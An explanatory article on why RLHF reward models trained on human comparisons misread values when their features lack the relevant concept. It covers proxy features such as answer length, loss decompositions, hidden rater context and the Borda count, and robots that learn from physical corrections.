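# Can a reward model learn values from human feedback when it lacks the concepts behind them?

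## What does it mean for a reward model to lack a concept?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and changes so that it gets more reward in future. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, or for a household robot that moves considerately around people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements instead. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps: developers collect people's evaluations of a system's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates those evaluations, and then optimise the system to score well under the reward model.

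*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised its present form. Keeping the reward model separate from the policy (the system that acts) lets developers train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and use it to score behaviour that no person has labelled.

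A reward model extends people's judgements to cases nobody judged, but only by using the properties it represents, and people may have judged by others. For example, a robot's reward model may contain no measure of distance from a person, and a chatbot's may contain nothing that corresponds to whether an answer is true. Concepts are properties like these, which people use to tell cases apart and value them.

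### From comparisons to a score

The usual feedback is a comparison: a person sees two answers to the same prompt, or two behaviours of a robot, and picks the better. To turn picks into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

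The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

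−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's, and pushes hardest where the prediction is most wrong. The loss doesn't include the reason for a choice, so a person who picked an answer because it was true leaves the same record as one who picked it because it was polite.

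Most reward models for text are language models with a new final part. An encoder φ turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the features, and a small reward head g turns the features into a score:

r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)).

The head is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, adds a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters. This reward model makes one pass through the comparison data. *CRISP* (2026) uses the same design with much smaller models to score cultural propriety. Some newer reward models write out a verdict in words instead, so they fit the split into encoder and head only loosely.

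After training, the reward model scores the policy's answers in place of the person, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Casper and colleagues write the objective as the expected learned reward plus a regulariser, such as a penalty for drifting far from the original model. People are involved again only if the developers collect new comparisons.

### Same features, same score

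If a reward model is split into an encoder φ and a function g that maps φ's features to a reward, the encoder lacks a concept when two cases can differ on that concept and still get the same features. If answers A and B differ on the concept but φ(x, A) = φ(x, B), then g(φ(x, A)) = g(φ(x, B)) for every possible g, whether a linear head or a deep network. The two answers get the same reward, so the predicted probability that people prefer A to B stays at one half however many comparisons they supply.

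A robot with hand-written features can lack a concept in exactly this sense. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that carries a coffee mug for someone who cares about efficiency, the mug's angle, and its distance from their possessions. If the robot has features only for efficiency and angle, a path over the person's laptop has the same feature values as an equally short path around it. Bobu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect designers to list in advance everything a person may care about, so hand-written features normally have gaps of this kind.

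Language models are a more awkward case because they almost always give different texts different features. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer with smooth components and random starting values will, with probability one, give any two different texts different features at the last token. They also proved that gradient training preserves this property. In billions of tests on six language models, they found no two texts with the same features. Exceptions require deliberate choices, such as rounding the model's numbers to a coarse grid.

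Taken literally, that would mean almost no concept is ever missing from a language model. Suppose two answers about when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas are identical except that one gives the right year, 1494, and the other gives 1497. Their features differ because the digits differ, and they would differ even in a model whose training data never mentioned the treaty. A useful reward model needs a difference that correlates with truth across many answers, so that a head fitted to some comparisons gets others right. For language models, then, "missing" has to mean that the features contain no such difference, or one too faint to use. Exact equality is an idealisation that simplifies the argument.

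Bobu and colleagues give a graded definition. A human concept is recoverable if some function maps the machine's features close to the human's in every situation, and *easily* recoverable if a linear function does. They care about the linear case because fitting a complicated function could take more labels than people can reasonably provide.

### Four situations behind one symptom

Suppose a reward model gives the 1494 answer and the 1497 answer nearly the same score, although its users want the true one. Four situations could produce this. To tell them apart, researchers mostly use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal features to predict a labelled property.

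| Situation | In the treaty example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is absent | The features contain nothing that separates true dates from false ones | No probe, simple or complex, sorts new answers better than chance, even with plenty of labels |
| It is there but hard to extract | The information exists in a form that a linear head cannot read | A complex probe, or a linear one at an earlier layer, succeeds where a linear probe of the last layer fails |
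| It is there but unused | A linear head could read it, but the trained head gives it little weight | A linear probe of the last layer succeeds, while the score barely moves when only the truth changes |
| The human judge could not see it | The judge did not know the date and picked on style | The judge's choices change after a look at a reference work |

A missing feature also needs a different repair from one that exists but fails to carry over to a new environment, as *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) argues for robots. Earlier methods responded to any mismatch by teaching the robot a new feature, even when it already had the right one. The list of features then grows without limit, which makes spurious correlations more likely. The paper proposes identifying the fault before repairing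 anything.

A probe's failure is weak evidence that the reward model lacks a concept, since the probe may have been too simple or trained on too little data. A large enough probe can also memorise its training examples by using the features unique to each text, so only its results on new questions count. This test is fairly strong for facts like the treaty's date, because the probe's labels never included that date. The information must therefore come from the encoder, unless the wording or plausibility of an answer gives it away.

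A model may represent a concept in a form that is hard for a reward head to extract. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares linear probes at different depths of models that process images and text. On three reward benchmarks, a probe at an earlier layer beat a probe at the last layer at every model size. This shows that the last layer, where a reward head normally sits, can be a poor layer to predict preferences from. The benchmarks measure agreement with preference labels in general, so the result is not specific to truth.

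A reward model could encode a concept but not use it when scoring. Image classifiers show how this can happen. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. On test pictures that included mismatched backgrounds, accuracy for the worst-affected group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It had learned features for the bird, but its last layer relied on the background. Their remedy is to retrain only that layer, on a small set of pictures where bird and background vary independently. Similarly, a reward model could encode whether a response is true and still score it by how fluent it is.

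Something similar is plausible in language models. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, distinguished correct from incorrect mathematical reasoning with about 80% accuracy. A probe alone cannot show whether a given reward head uses such information.

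The line between a concept a network doesn't use and one it lacks is not always sharp. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked an easy image (a handwritten digit) on a harder one, with the digit as the misleading cue. When the digit matched the label in every training example, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group. The researchers could still decode the harder image well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) also found last-layer retraining insufficient on a digit-and-photograph dataset, and suggests that intermediate layers may have lost some of the information. That network did worse on fine distinctions but still separated vehicles from animals with 96.83% accuracy, against 98.30% for a baseline.

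When the judge cannot see a feature, the labels are at fault, and a perfect encoder would not fix them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate this case from the others by distinguishing the features a behaviour has from the features a person believes it has. For example, a person may value correctness in a mathematical proof but be unable to check it.

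These situations can also occur together: a judge who misses some errors may be training a model whose encoder misses others.

### When the encoder can change

If developers freeze the encoder and train only the head, a missing concept stays missing, because comparisons cannot change the features. Many developers fine-tune the whole model, as *CRISP* does, so the gap need not be permanent. Suppose the two treaty answers did start with identical features. The comparison would not change the head, since both answers give it the same inputs. It would generally change the encoder's parameters, though, because the texts differ and a small change in those parameters moves their features by different amounts. Training can therefore make the features differ. It cannot do this when the inputs themselves are identical, as when a robot's camera never captures the person.

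*DiT-Reward* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning improves reward models for generated images. With an 8.1-billion-parameter image generator kept frozen, a head of about 10 million parameters agreed with human choices 57.5% to 78.0% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Fine-tuning the generator as well added 5.3 to 9.5 percentage points. So the frozen features already held much of what people were judging by, and fine-tuning made more of it usable.

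Fine-tuning can also damage pretrained features. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compares the two approaches with only 8,000 training examples. The fine-tuned model was better on data like its training data (66.1% against 62.2%), worse on one outside benchmark (65.1% against 68.8%), and practically tied on another. The paper attributes the worse result to distorted pretrained features and reports that enough data reverses the disadvantage. *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that training a classifier can leave its features worse than the pretrained ones if the valued feature predicts the labels more noisily than the spurious one does. Partial freezing does not reliably help. In *GRAM* (2025), it raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's score on one benchmark by 2.6 points, but it brought no similar gain for a 3-billion-parameter model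 and could lower accuracy on familiar data.

All of these figures measure overall accuracy. None shows a particular concept appearing in an encoder or vanishing from it.

### Misspecified or misgeneralised

Casper and colleagues made a related distinction in their 2023 survey, which sorts the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They call a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take something other than RLHF. Limits on what human judges can see count as feedback problems. Within the reward model, the survey separates misspecification from misgeneralisation and classes both as fundamental.

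A reward model is misspecified when its form cannot express what people value. One of the survey's examples is feedback that depends on circumstances missing from the data the model receives. Another is a single reward function fitted to people who disagree, and the survey cites studies that found agreement rates between 63% and 77%. A reward model misgeneralises when the labels are correct and an adequate reward function is available, but training settles on a different one that fits the same data. Casper and colleagues note that many reward functions can fit the data even with unlimited examples.

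*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes an experiment in which a reward head misgeneralised. A person always wrote the preferred caption for each image and a model wrote the rejected one, and the head learned to detect human authorship. On a benchmark where models wrote both responses, it scored 36%, worse than guessing.

If the encoder is fixed and lacks a concept, the reward model is misspecified, because no head can produce the right reward. If the encoder represents the concept but the head does not use it, the model has misgeneralised, because a better head exists and training did not find it. When a concept is hard to extract, which of these applies depends on the head, since a linear head cannot express the right reward but a more flexible one might. Fine-tuning makes the distinction less clear because it changes the encoder, which lets the model express many more rewards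 than its starting features allow. A concept that was missing at the start may therefore be one that training could have built but did not.

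## What does a reward model learn from judgements about something it cannot represent?

When people choose answers for their accuracy and the encoder has no feature for accuracy, the reward model often learns to reward a proxy feature instead. This is a feature the encoder does represent, such as length or a confident tone, that correlates with accuracy in the training data. People's choices act as noise in training only if accuracy is unrelated to everything the encoder represents.

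### Accuracy and length

Suppose an encoder represents only whether an answer is long or short. The raters who compare answers care only about accuracy. For them, an accurate answer has a reward of 2 and an inaccurate one has a reward of 0, and they choose between answers with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Each pair has one long and one short answer. Exactly one of the two is accurate, and in 80% of pairs it is the long one.

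A rater picks the accurate answer with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The long answer therefore wins 88.1% of the time when it is accurate and 11.9% of the time when it isn't, so its overall win rate is

0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728.

The reward head can only give long answers a bonus w over short ones, so it predicts that the long answer wins with probability σ(w). Each win for a long answer raises w in proportion to 1 − σ(w), and each win for a short answer lowers it in proportion to σ(w). These changes cancel when σ(w) equals the long answers' observed win rate of 0.728, so w settles at about 0.99. Raters give length no value, so its true weight is 0.

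More data does not help. The standard error of w is about 0.07 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.007 after 100,000, so extra comparisons only pin the weight more tightly to 0.99. What does change the weight is how closely length tracks accuracy in the training pairs:

| Pairs in which the long answer is accurate | How often the long answer wins | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 57.6% | 0.31 |
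| 80% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 95% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 100% | 88.1% | 2 |

In the first row the choices really do look like coin flips. In the last, length inherits the whole reward for accuracy.

The fitting procedure worked as intended in all of these cases, since no other prediction based on length alone matches the raters' choices better. In the 80% case, on new pairs from the same source, the model agrees with raters 72.8% of the time and scores the accurate answer higher 80% of the time. That agreement rate wouldn't look unusual to a developer, because the rates in Casper and colleagues' survey ranged from 63% to 77%.

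Relying on length becomes a problem when the link between length and accuracy changes. Suppose the long answer is accurate in only 20% of later pairs. The model still scores the long answer higher every time, so it picks the accurate answer in only 20% of pairs. It still predicts that raters will choose the long answer 72.8% of the time, but they would choose it only 27.2% of the time.

If the encoder also represented accuracy, training on the same comparisons would give accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0. This is possible because the short answer is accurate in some pairs, and raters mostly choose it in those pairs. If the long answer were accurate in every training pair, the comparisons would not show whether to reward accuracy or length, even if the encoder represented both.

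Statisticians call this kind of error omitted-variable bias. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows it in a causal diagram where the learner cannot observe some of the features that determine the true reward, but can observe nuisance features that do not affect it. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) uses a similar diagram for length in language models. It adds that annotators may themselves prefer longer text, so a real reward model's length bias can be partly a proxy for something else and partly an accurate reflection of the annotators' preference.

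Real encoders have many features, and training gives weight to all those that help predict the choices. Suppose the encoder also represents whether an answer cites a source, and that exactly one answer in each pair does. The answer with the citation is the accurate one in 80% of pairs, and length and citation are independent given which answer is accurate. Training now gives each of the two features a weight of about 0.81. When both favour the same answer, that answer is accurate 94% of the time, and the model is rightly more confident than it was with length alone. With enough such features, a reward model could track accuracy closely on familiar data without representing it, as long as the correlations last.

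A missing concept also affects training when it is unrelated to every represented feature. Suppose raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and politeness a weight of 1, but the encoder represents only politeness. If each pair has one accurate answer and one polite answer, and these are the same answer half the time, the polite answer wins (σ(3) + σ(−1)) / 2 = 61.1% of the time. The reward model then gives politeness a weight of 0.45 instead of 1. The weight has the right sign but is too small because the model can only treat the effect of accuracy on raters' choices as noise.

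### Splitting the error in two

How much does a coarse encoder cost in general? Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an exact answer for the training loss. They allow every rater to have different values. For a prompt and two answers, three probabilities matter:

- p̄ is the pooled probability that raters prefer the first answer, averaged over all raters.
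- p̃ is the average of p̄ over all pairs of answers to that prompt that have the same features as this pair.
- σ(Δr) is the reward model's prediction, where Δr is the first answer's score minus the second's.

To compare probabilities they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. Let L be the reward model's average loss and L\* the loss of an ideal predictor that knows p̄ for every pair. The difference is the excess loss, and

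L − L\* = E[D(p̄‖p̃)] + E[D(p̃‖σ(Δr))],

where E is the average over prompts and pairs.

The first term is the embedding loss, the information lost when the encoder assigns the same features to different answers. No reward head can reduce this loss. The second term is the agreement cost, the gap between the group averages and what a single score per answer can reproduce.

The split is exact because the reward model must make the same prediction for every pair in a group of indistinguishable pairs, so the group's preferences affect the second term only through their average.

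The same decomposition applies to the length example if all its pairs are pooled. The model's loss is 0.585, and a model that also represented which answer was accurate would reach 0.365. The difference of 0.22 is all embedding loss. The agreement cost is zero, because a weight of 0.99 on length reproduces the long answers' average win rate exactly. A reward head can therefore predict choices as well as its encoder allows and still reward a feature nobody values. The decomposition measures how well the model predicts choices on the training distribution, and it has no term for crediting the wrong feature.

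### Richer features when raters disagree

Agreement cost appears when no single scale fits the pooled preferences. Dong and colleagues illustrate it with three answers to one prompt. Raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each with probability 2/3. This can happen even when every rater is consistent. Three raters who rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and always follow their rankings, produce these probabilities. The pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it in voting.

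A reward model has to give each of the three answers a single score. To predict that one answer is preferred to another with probability 2/3, it must score the first higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Answer 1 would therefore have to score 0.69 above answer 2, answer 2 the same amount above answer 3, and answer 3 the same amount above answer 1. These differences add up to about 2.08, but the differences around a cycle of scores must add up to zero, so no scores can fit all three comparisons.

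Answers 1, 2 and 3 have the binary features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A coarse encoder keeps only the first feature, so answers 1 and 3 look identical and must get the same score. The model then predicts that raters will prefer answer 3 to answer 1 with probability 1/2, but the true probability is 2/3. A rich encoder keeps both features, so the model can score all three answers separately, but no scores can reproduce the cycle in the raters' preferences.

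Under either encoder, the best the head can do is give all three answers the same score, which leaves an excess loss of D(2/3‖1/2) = 0.057 for each pair of different answers. Dong and colleagues draw both answers at random from the three, so a third of draws pair an answer with itself and have no excess loss, which brings the average to 0.038. With the coarse encoder, all of this is embedding loss, because the group averages are one half everywhere and equal scores match them. The rich encoder's second feature leaves the total unchanged, but all of it is now agreement cost.

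This qualifies the paper's claim that richer representations can hurt. If a richer encoder only adds distinctions to a coarser one, the head can ignore them and produce every reward it could before, so the best achievable loss cannot rise. The part of that loss that no further feature will remove can still rise. Adding features to fix a poor fit will help while embedding loss dominates, but not once the remaining loss comes from disagreement among raters.

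The paper proves a two-part lower bound on the excess loss. The first part is twice the mean squared gap between p̄ and p̃, which cannot grow as the encoder gains distinctions. The second depends on how often three randomly drawn answers form a cycle in the group averages, and a lower bound on this part cannot fall as the encoder gains distinctions. In the three-answer example, the full bound is 0.037 for the coarse encoder, close to the true excess loss of 0.038, but only 0.012 for the rich one. The bound applies only to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the group averages. Two lower bounds moving in opposite directions don't establish that the excess loss itself rises.

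The experiments look more favourable to the paper's claim. Dong and colleagues used synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbot replies). They used a pretrained sentence encoder to turn each joke, sushi type or reply into features, and varied the number of dimensions they kept. They gave one score to each group of items with the same reduced features.

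On all three datasets, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though the paper presents this only as a possibility for MT-Bench. The paper plots these losses without giving values, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

A best-fitting head on nested features could not produce that minimum, so something else must contribute. One possible cause is that the researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent with a shrinking step size, which may have stopped short of the optimum when there were many groups. They also ran a version for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that version, they averaged the scores from a fixed policy within each group and did not refit them, so a finer grouping could do worse. The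 experiments support the shift from one kind of loss to the other more strongly than they support an ideal number of dimensions.

Training the encoder and the head together does not guarantee a good balance either. In a synthetic test, Dong and colleagues alternated between fitting the reward model and shifting the distribution of answers towards high-scoring ones. Over ten rounds, the total excess loss increased. Both the answers and the reward model changed, so the test combines the two effects.

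### When the missing variable is outside the answer

A cycle like the one above disappears if the reward model's input identifies the rater, because each rater's ranking fits a scale. The rater's identity is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as information that affects the feedback but that the reward model never receives as input. Other examples are the instructions a rater was following, the day of the week, and passing errors of judgement. Fine-tuning the encoder does not help unless the input reveals this information.

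Their main illustration is a chatbot that helps school students apply to university in the United States. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is a small nuisance to the 80% of users with high incomes, worth −1 to each, and is worth +10 to each of the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so showing it does more good than harm. But users prefer to leave it out in 80% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives showing it a reward of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to leaving it out, and a chatbot trained on that reward will leave it out.

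A comparison records which option a person preferred but not by how much. With only two options, the learned reward follows the majority. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats an answer drawn from the alternatives, counting a comparison with itself as one half. Their theorem states that, with unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any value on any answer, answer A gets a higher learned reward than answer B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. Their proof includes a small penalty on large rewards, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the same result without it.

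As with the weight on length, training stops when the pushes on each answer's reward balance. This happens when the answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, which is its Borda count. An answer with reward t has a predicted average win rate equal to the average of σ(t − r(c)) over all answers c, where r(c) is the learned reward of c. That average increases with t, so answers with higher Borda counts must have higher rewards.

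The Pell Grant example might suggest that the learned reward goes wrong only where the majority opposes the better option. An example from the paper's appendix rules this out. In the version below, the hidden context is which of three groups a rater belongs to, and every rater always picks the answer with the higher value:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
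| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Learned reward, with C set to 0 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, even though A has by far the highest average value and beats each rival with 60% of the vote. B loses narrowly to A but beats C with 90%, which lifts B's average share of the vote above A's. The fitted model predicts that raters prefer A to B 46% of the time, but they actually do so 60% of the time.

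C affects the result only because raters compare it with A and B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the theorem for any distribution of comparison candidates, so an answer's reward depends on which answers it is compared with. In the table, C makes up a third of the candidates. If A and B stay equally common and C falls below a quarter, A has the higher count and therefore the higher reward, although nobody's values have changed. A developer who samples fewer bad answers for comparison can therefore change which good answer gets the higher reward.

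Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting also rewards raters for misreporting their preferences. The 60% who favour A truly rank B second. If some of them, making up slightly more than 10% of all raters, claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would drop below A's and A would come first. To do this, raters would have to know or guess how the developer uses their answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average value from such comparisons. Their example has two answers, A and B, and two equally common groups of raters. A is worth 0 to everyone in both of the cases they compare. In the first case, B is worth 3 to one group and −1 to the other, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 and −3, an average of −1. Raters split evenly between A and B in both cases, so the data are identical, but B is better on average only in the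 first. Any method that gives the same output for the same data must therefore get at least one case wrong.

The learned reward still ranks answers by average value if the hidden context acts as random noise that is independent for each answer and has the same distribution for all of them, provided that small differences in the noise can occur. The politeness example was like this, since the missing concept varied in the same way for polite and impolite answers. The ranking becomes unreliable when the hidden variable matters much more for some answers than for others, as income does for the Pell Grant.

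Average value isn't always the better standard either. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme values, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of a small group with very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge both effects, and warn developers only against treating a learned reward as an average of people's values.

Raters who share values can produce similar distortions if they pay more attention to some pairs than to others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models this by multiplying the difference in value between two answers by an attention factor that is not given to the reward model. Suppose A is worth 2.2 more than C, and B is worth 2 more. Raters who attend fully to B against C choose B 88% of the time. If their attention to A against C is a tenth as strong, they choose A only 55% of the time. A reward model trained on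 these two kinds of pair will rank B above A, however many comparisons it gets. The paper also shows that uneven attention can create cycles, so a cycle in the data does not prove that raters disagree about what is good.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context in language models with HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in some of its comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A reward model trained on both kinds receives no record of which criterion applied. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on each kind of comparison separately and on both together. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

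| Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with the instruction hidden | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures. Because it gives a single score, a large advantage in helpfulness can outweigh harm when the two aims conflict.

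The researchers had to change the dataset to keep the instruction hidden. In the original data, most of the harmlessness comparisons used prompts that people had written to provoke harmful behaviour, while most of the helpfulness prompts were innocent. The first reward models learned this difference and scored by harmlessness on provocative prompts and by helpfulness on innocent ones, so the type of prompt served as a proxy for the missing instruction. To break the link, the researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim. When GPT-3.5 used the same aim as the original raters, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. The 25.1% therefore applies to a dataset built so that no feature the reward model could represent would substitute for the missing variable. The effect would probably have been weaker with the unmodified data.

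## Can a learner tell that feedback concerns a concept it lacks?

A learner can sometimes tell that feedback concerns a concept it lacks. If none of its features explains a piece of feedback well, a missing concept may be the reason, and the learner can then learn less from that feedback. This has worked for robots that people push or guide by hand. It is harder with comparisons, which contain much less information, and it fails when a proxy feature explains the feedback well.

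### A misread push

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying an object near a person. She pushes the arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her body. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. The push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

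This happens because of how the robot updates its weights. It gives each path ξ a cost θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the path's feature values and θ their weights, and it follows the cheapest path. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) When someone pushes, the robot bends its planned path ξ_R in the direction of the push and treats the result, ξ_H, as what the person wanted. The usual update is

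θ_new = θ − α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)),

where α is a step size. A push that reduces the distance to the table raises the cost of that distance, so the robot plans lower paths. The same goes for every other feature that the push changes, whether or not the person meant to change it.

A robot that keeps a probability for each possible θ, instead of a single guess, can still miss that it lacks a concept, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the robot already has. Suppose it has two: the person wants the arm low, or she doesn't care about its height. If her push had a probability of 0.002 under the first and 0.0005 under the second, neither explains it well. But only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so a robot that starts from even odds ends up 80% sure that she wants the arm low, and three such pushes make it 98% sure.

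### Measuring wasted effort

The remedy in the 2018 paper relies on people not wasting effort. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it down, so a mostly sideways push suggests that she wanted something else.

The paper models people as noisily rational, which means they usually choose pushes that take little effort and lead to a path they prefer. A number β sets how reliably they do so. Their pushes are random at β = 0 and nearly perfect at very high β. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Ideally the robot would infer β and θ together, but that takes too long while the arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues split the problem into three steps.

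First, the robot estimates β. It computes u\*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values as the actual push u. The wasted effort is |u|² − |u\*|². Under a simplified model of the person, the probability of the push is proportional to β^(k/2) · exp(−β(|u|² − |u\*|²)), where k is the number of dimensions of the push. The value of β that makes the push most probable is

β̂ = k / (2(|u|² − |u\*|²)).

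For an arm with seven joints, k is 7. Suppose a push of strength 5 points mostly sideways and lowers the arm no more than a downward push of strength 1 would. The wasted effort is 5² − 1² = 24, so β̂ is about 0.15. If lowering the arm that far had required a push of strength 4.9, the wasted effort would be only about 1 and β̂ would be about 3.5.

Second, the robot uses β̂ to calculate the probability that the correction is relevant, meaning that it concerns a feature the robot has. The researchers had already collected pushes whose purpose they knew, and had fitted one distribution of β̂ to the relevant pushes and another to the irrelevant ones. The robot applies Bayes' rule to these two distributions, starting from even odds.

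Third, the robot scales its update:

θ_new = θ − α · w · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

The factor w is the probability that the correction is relevant, after also accounting for how well the new weights explain the change in features. When w = 1, the update is the usual one, and when w = 0, the weights don't change.

This limits the damage, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep away from the person. A low β̂ doesn't show which feature is missing, and teaching the robot that feature is a separate problem.

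### Two studies with 12 people each

To test β̂ offline, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. Participants adjusted the arm's distance from the table or from themselves, or the angle of the cup. The arm followed a fixed path and did not learn from the corrections. Afterwards, the researchers computed β̂ for each push as if the robot's model included only some of these features, so the same push could count as relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another.

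Relevant corrections had significantly higher β̂ (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Irrelevant corrections still changed the robot's features noticeably, so the usual update would have learned from them.

The effect is reliable but small. Its F value implies that relevance accounts for only about 2% of the variance in β̂. Estimates clustered near zero for irrelevant pushes but varied widely for relevant ones. A high β̂ is therefore decent evidence that a push is relevant, but a low β̂ could come from either an irrelevant push or a clumsy relevant one.

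In the online study, the robot learned from 12 participants' corrections as they made them. It carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the necessary feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers compared the scaled update with the usual one by measuring regret, the gap in feature values between the robot's path and the path they had asked participants to teach.

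When the robot lacked the feature, the scaled update led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991), so the added caution did no detectable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update. They did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is to be expected because the method only avoids learning the wrong thing.

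None of the online tasks involved distance to the person, so the study did not directly test the paper's opening example. The robot also relied on the distributions of β̂ from the offline test, which used the same model of arm and similar corrections. A robot in someone's home would need its own labelled pushes.

### Full demonstrations

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to demonstrations, where a person guides the robot's arm along a complete path. The robot can process a demonstration afterwards, so it has time to infer θ and β together. It considered 19 values of θ, each a set of weights on three features (efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop), and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. If only low values of β are probable for every θ,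 a feature may be missing.

Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop:

| What people demonstrated | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop, whenever the path also happened to avoid it |
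| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

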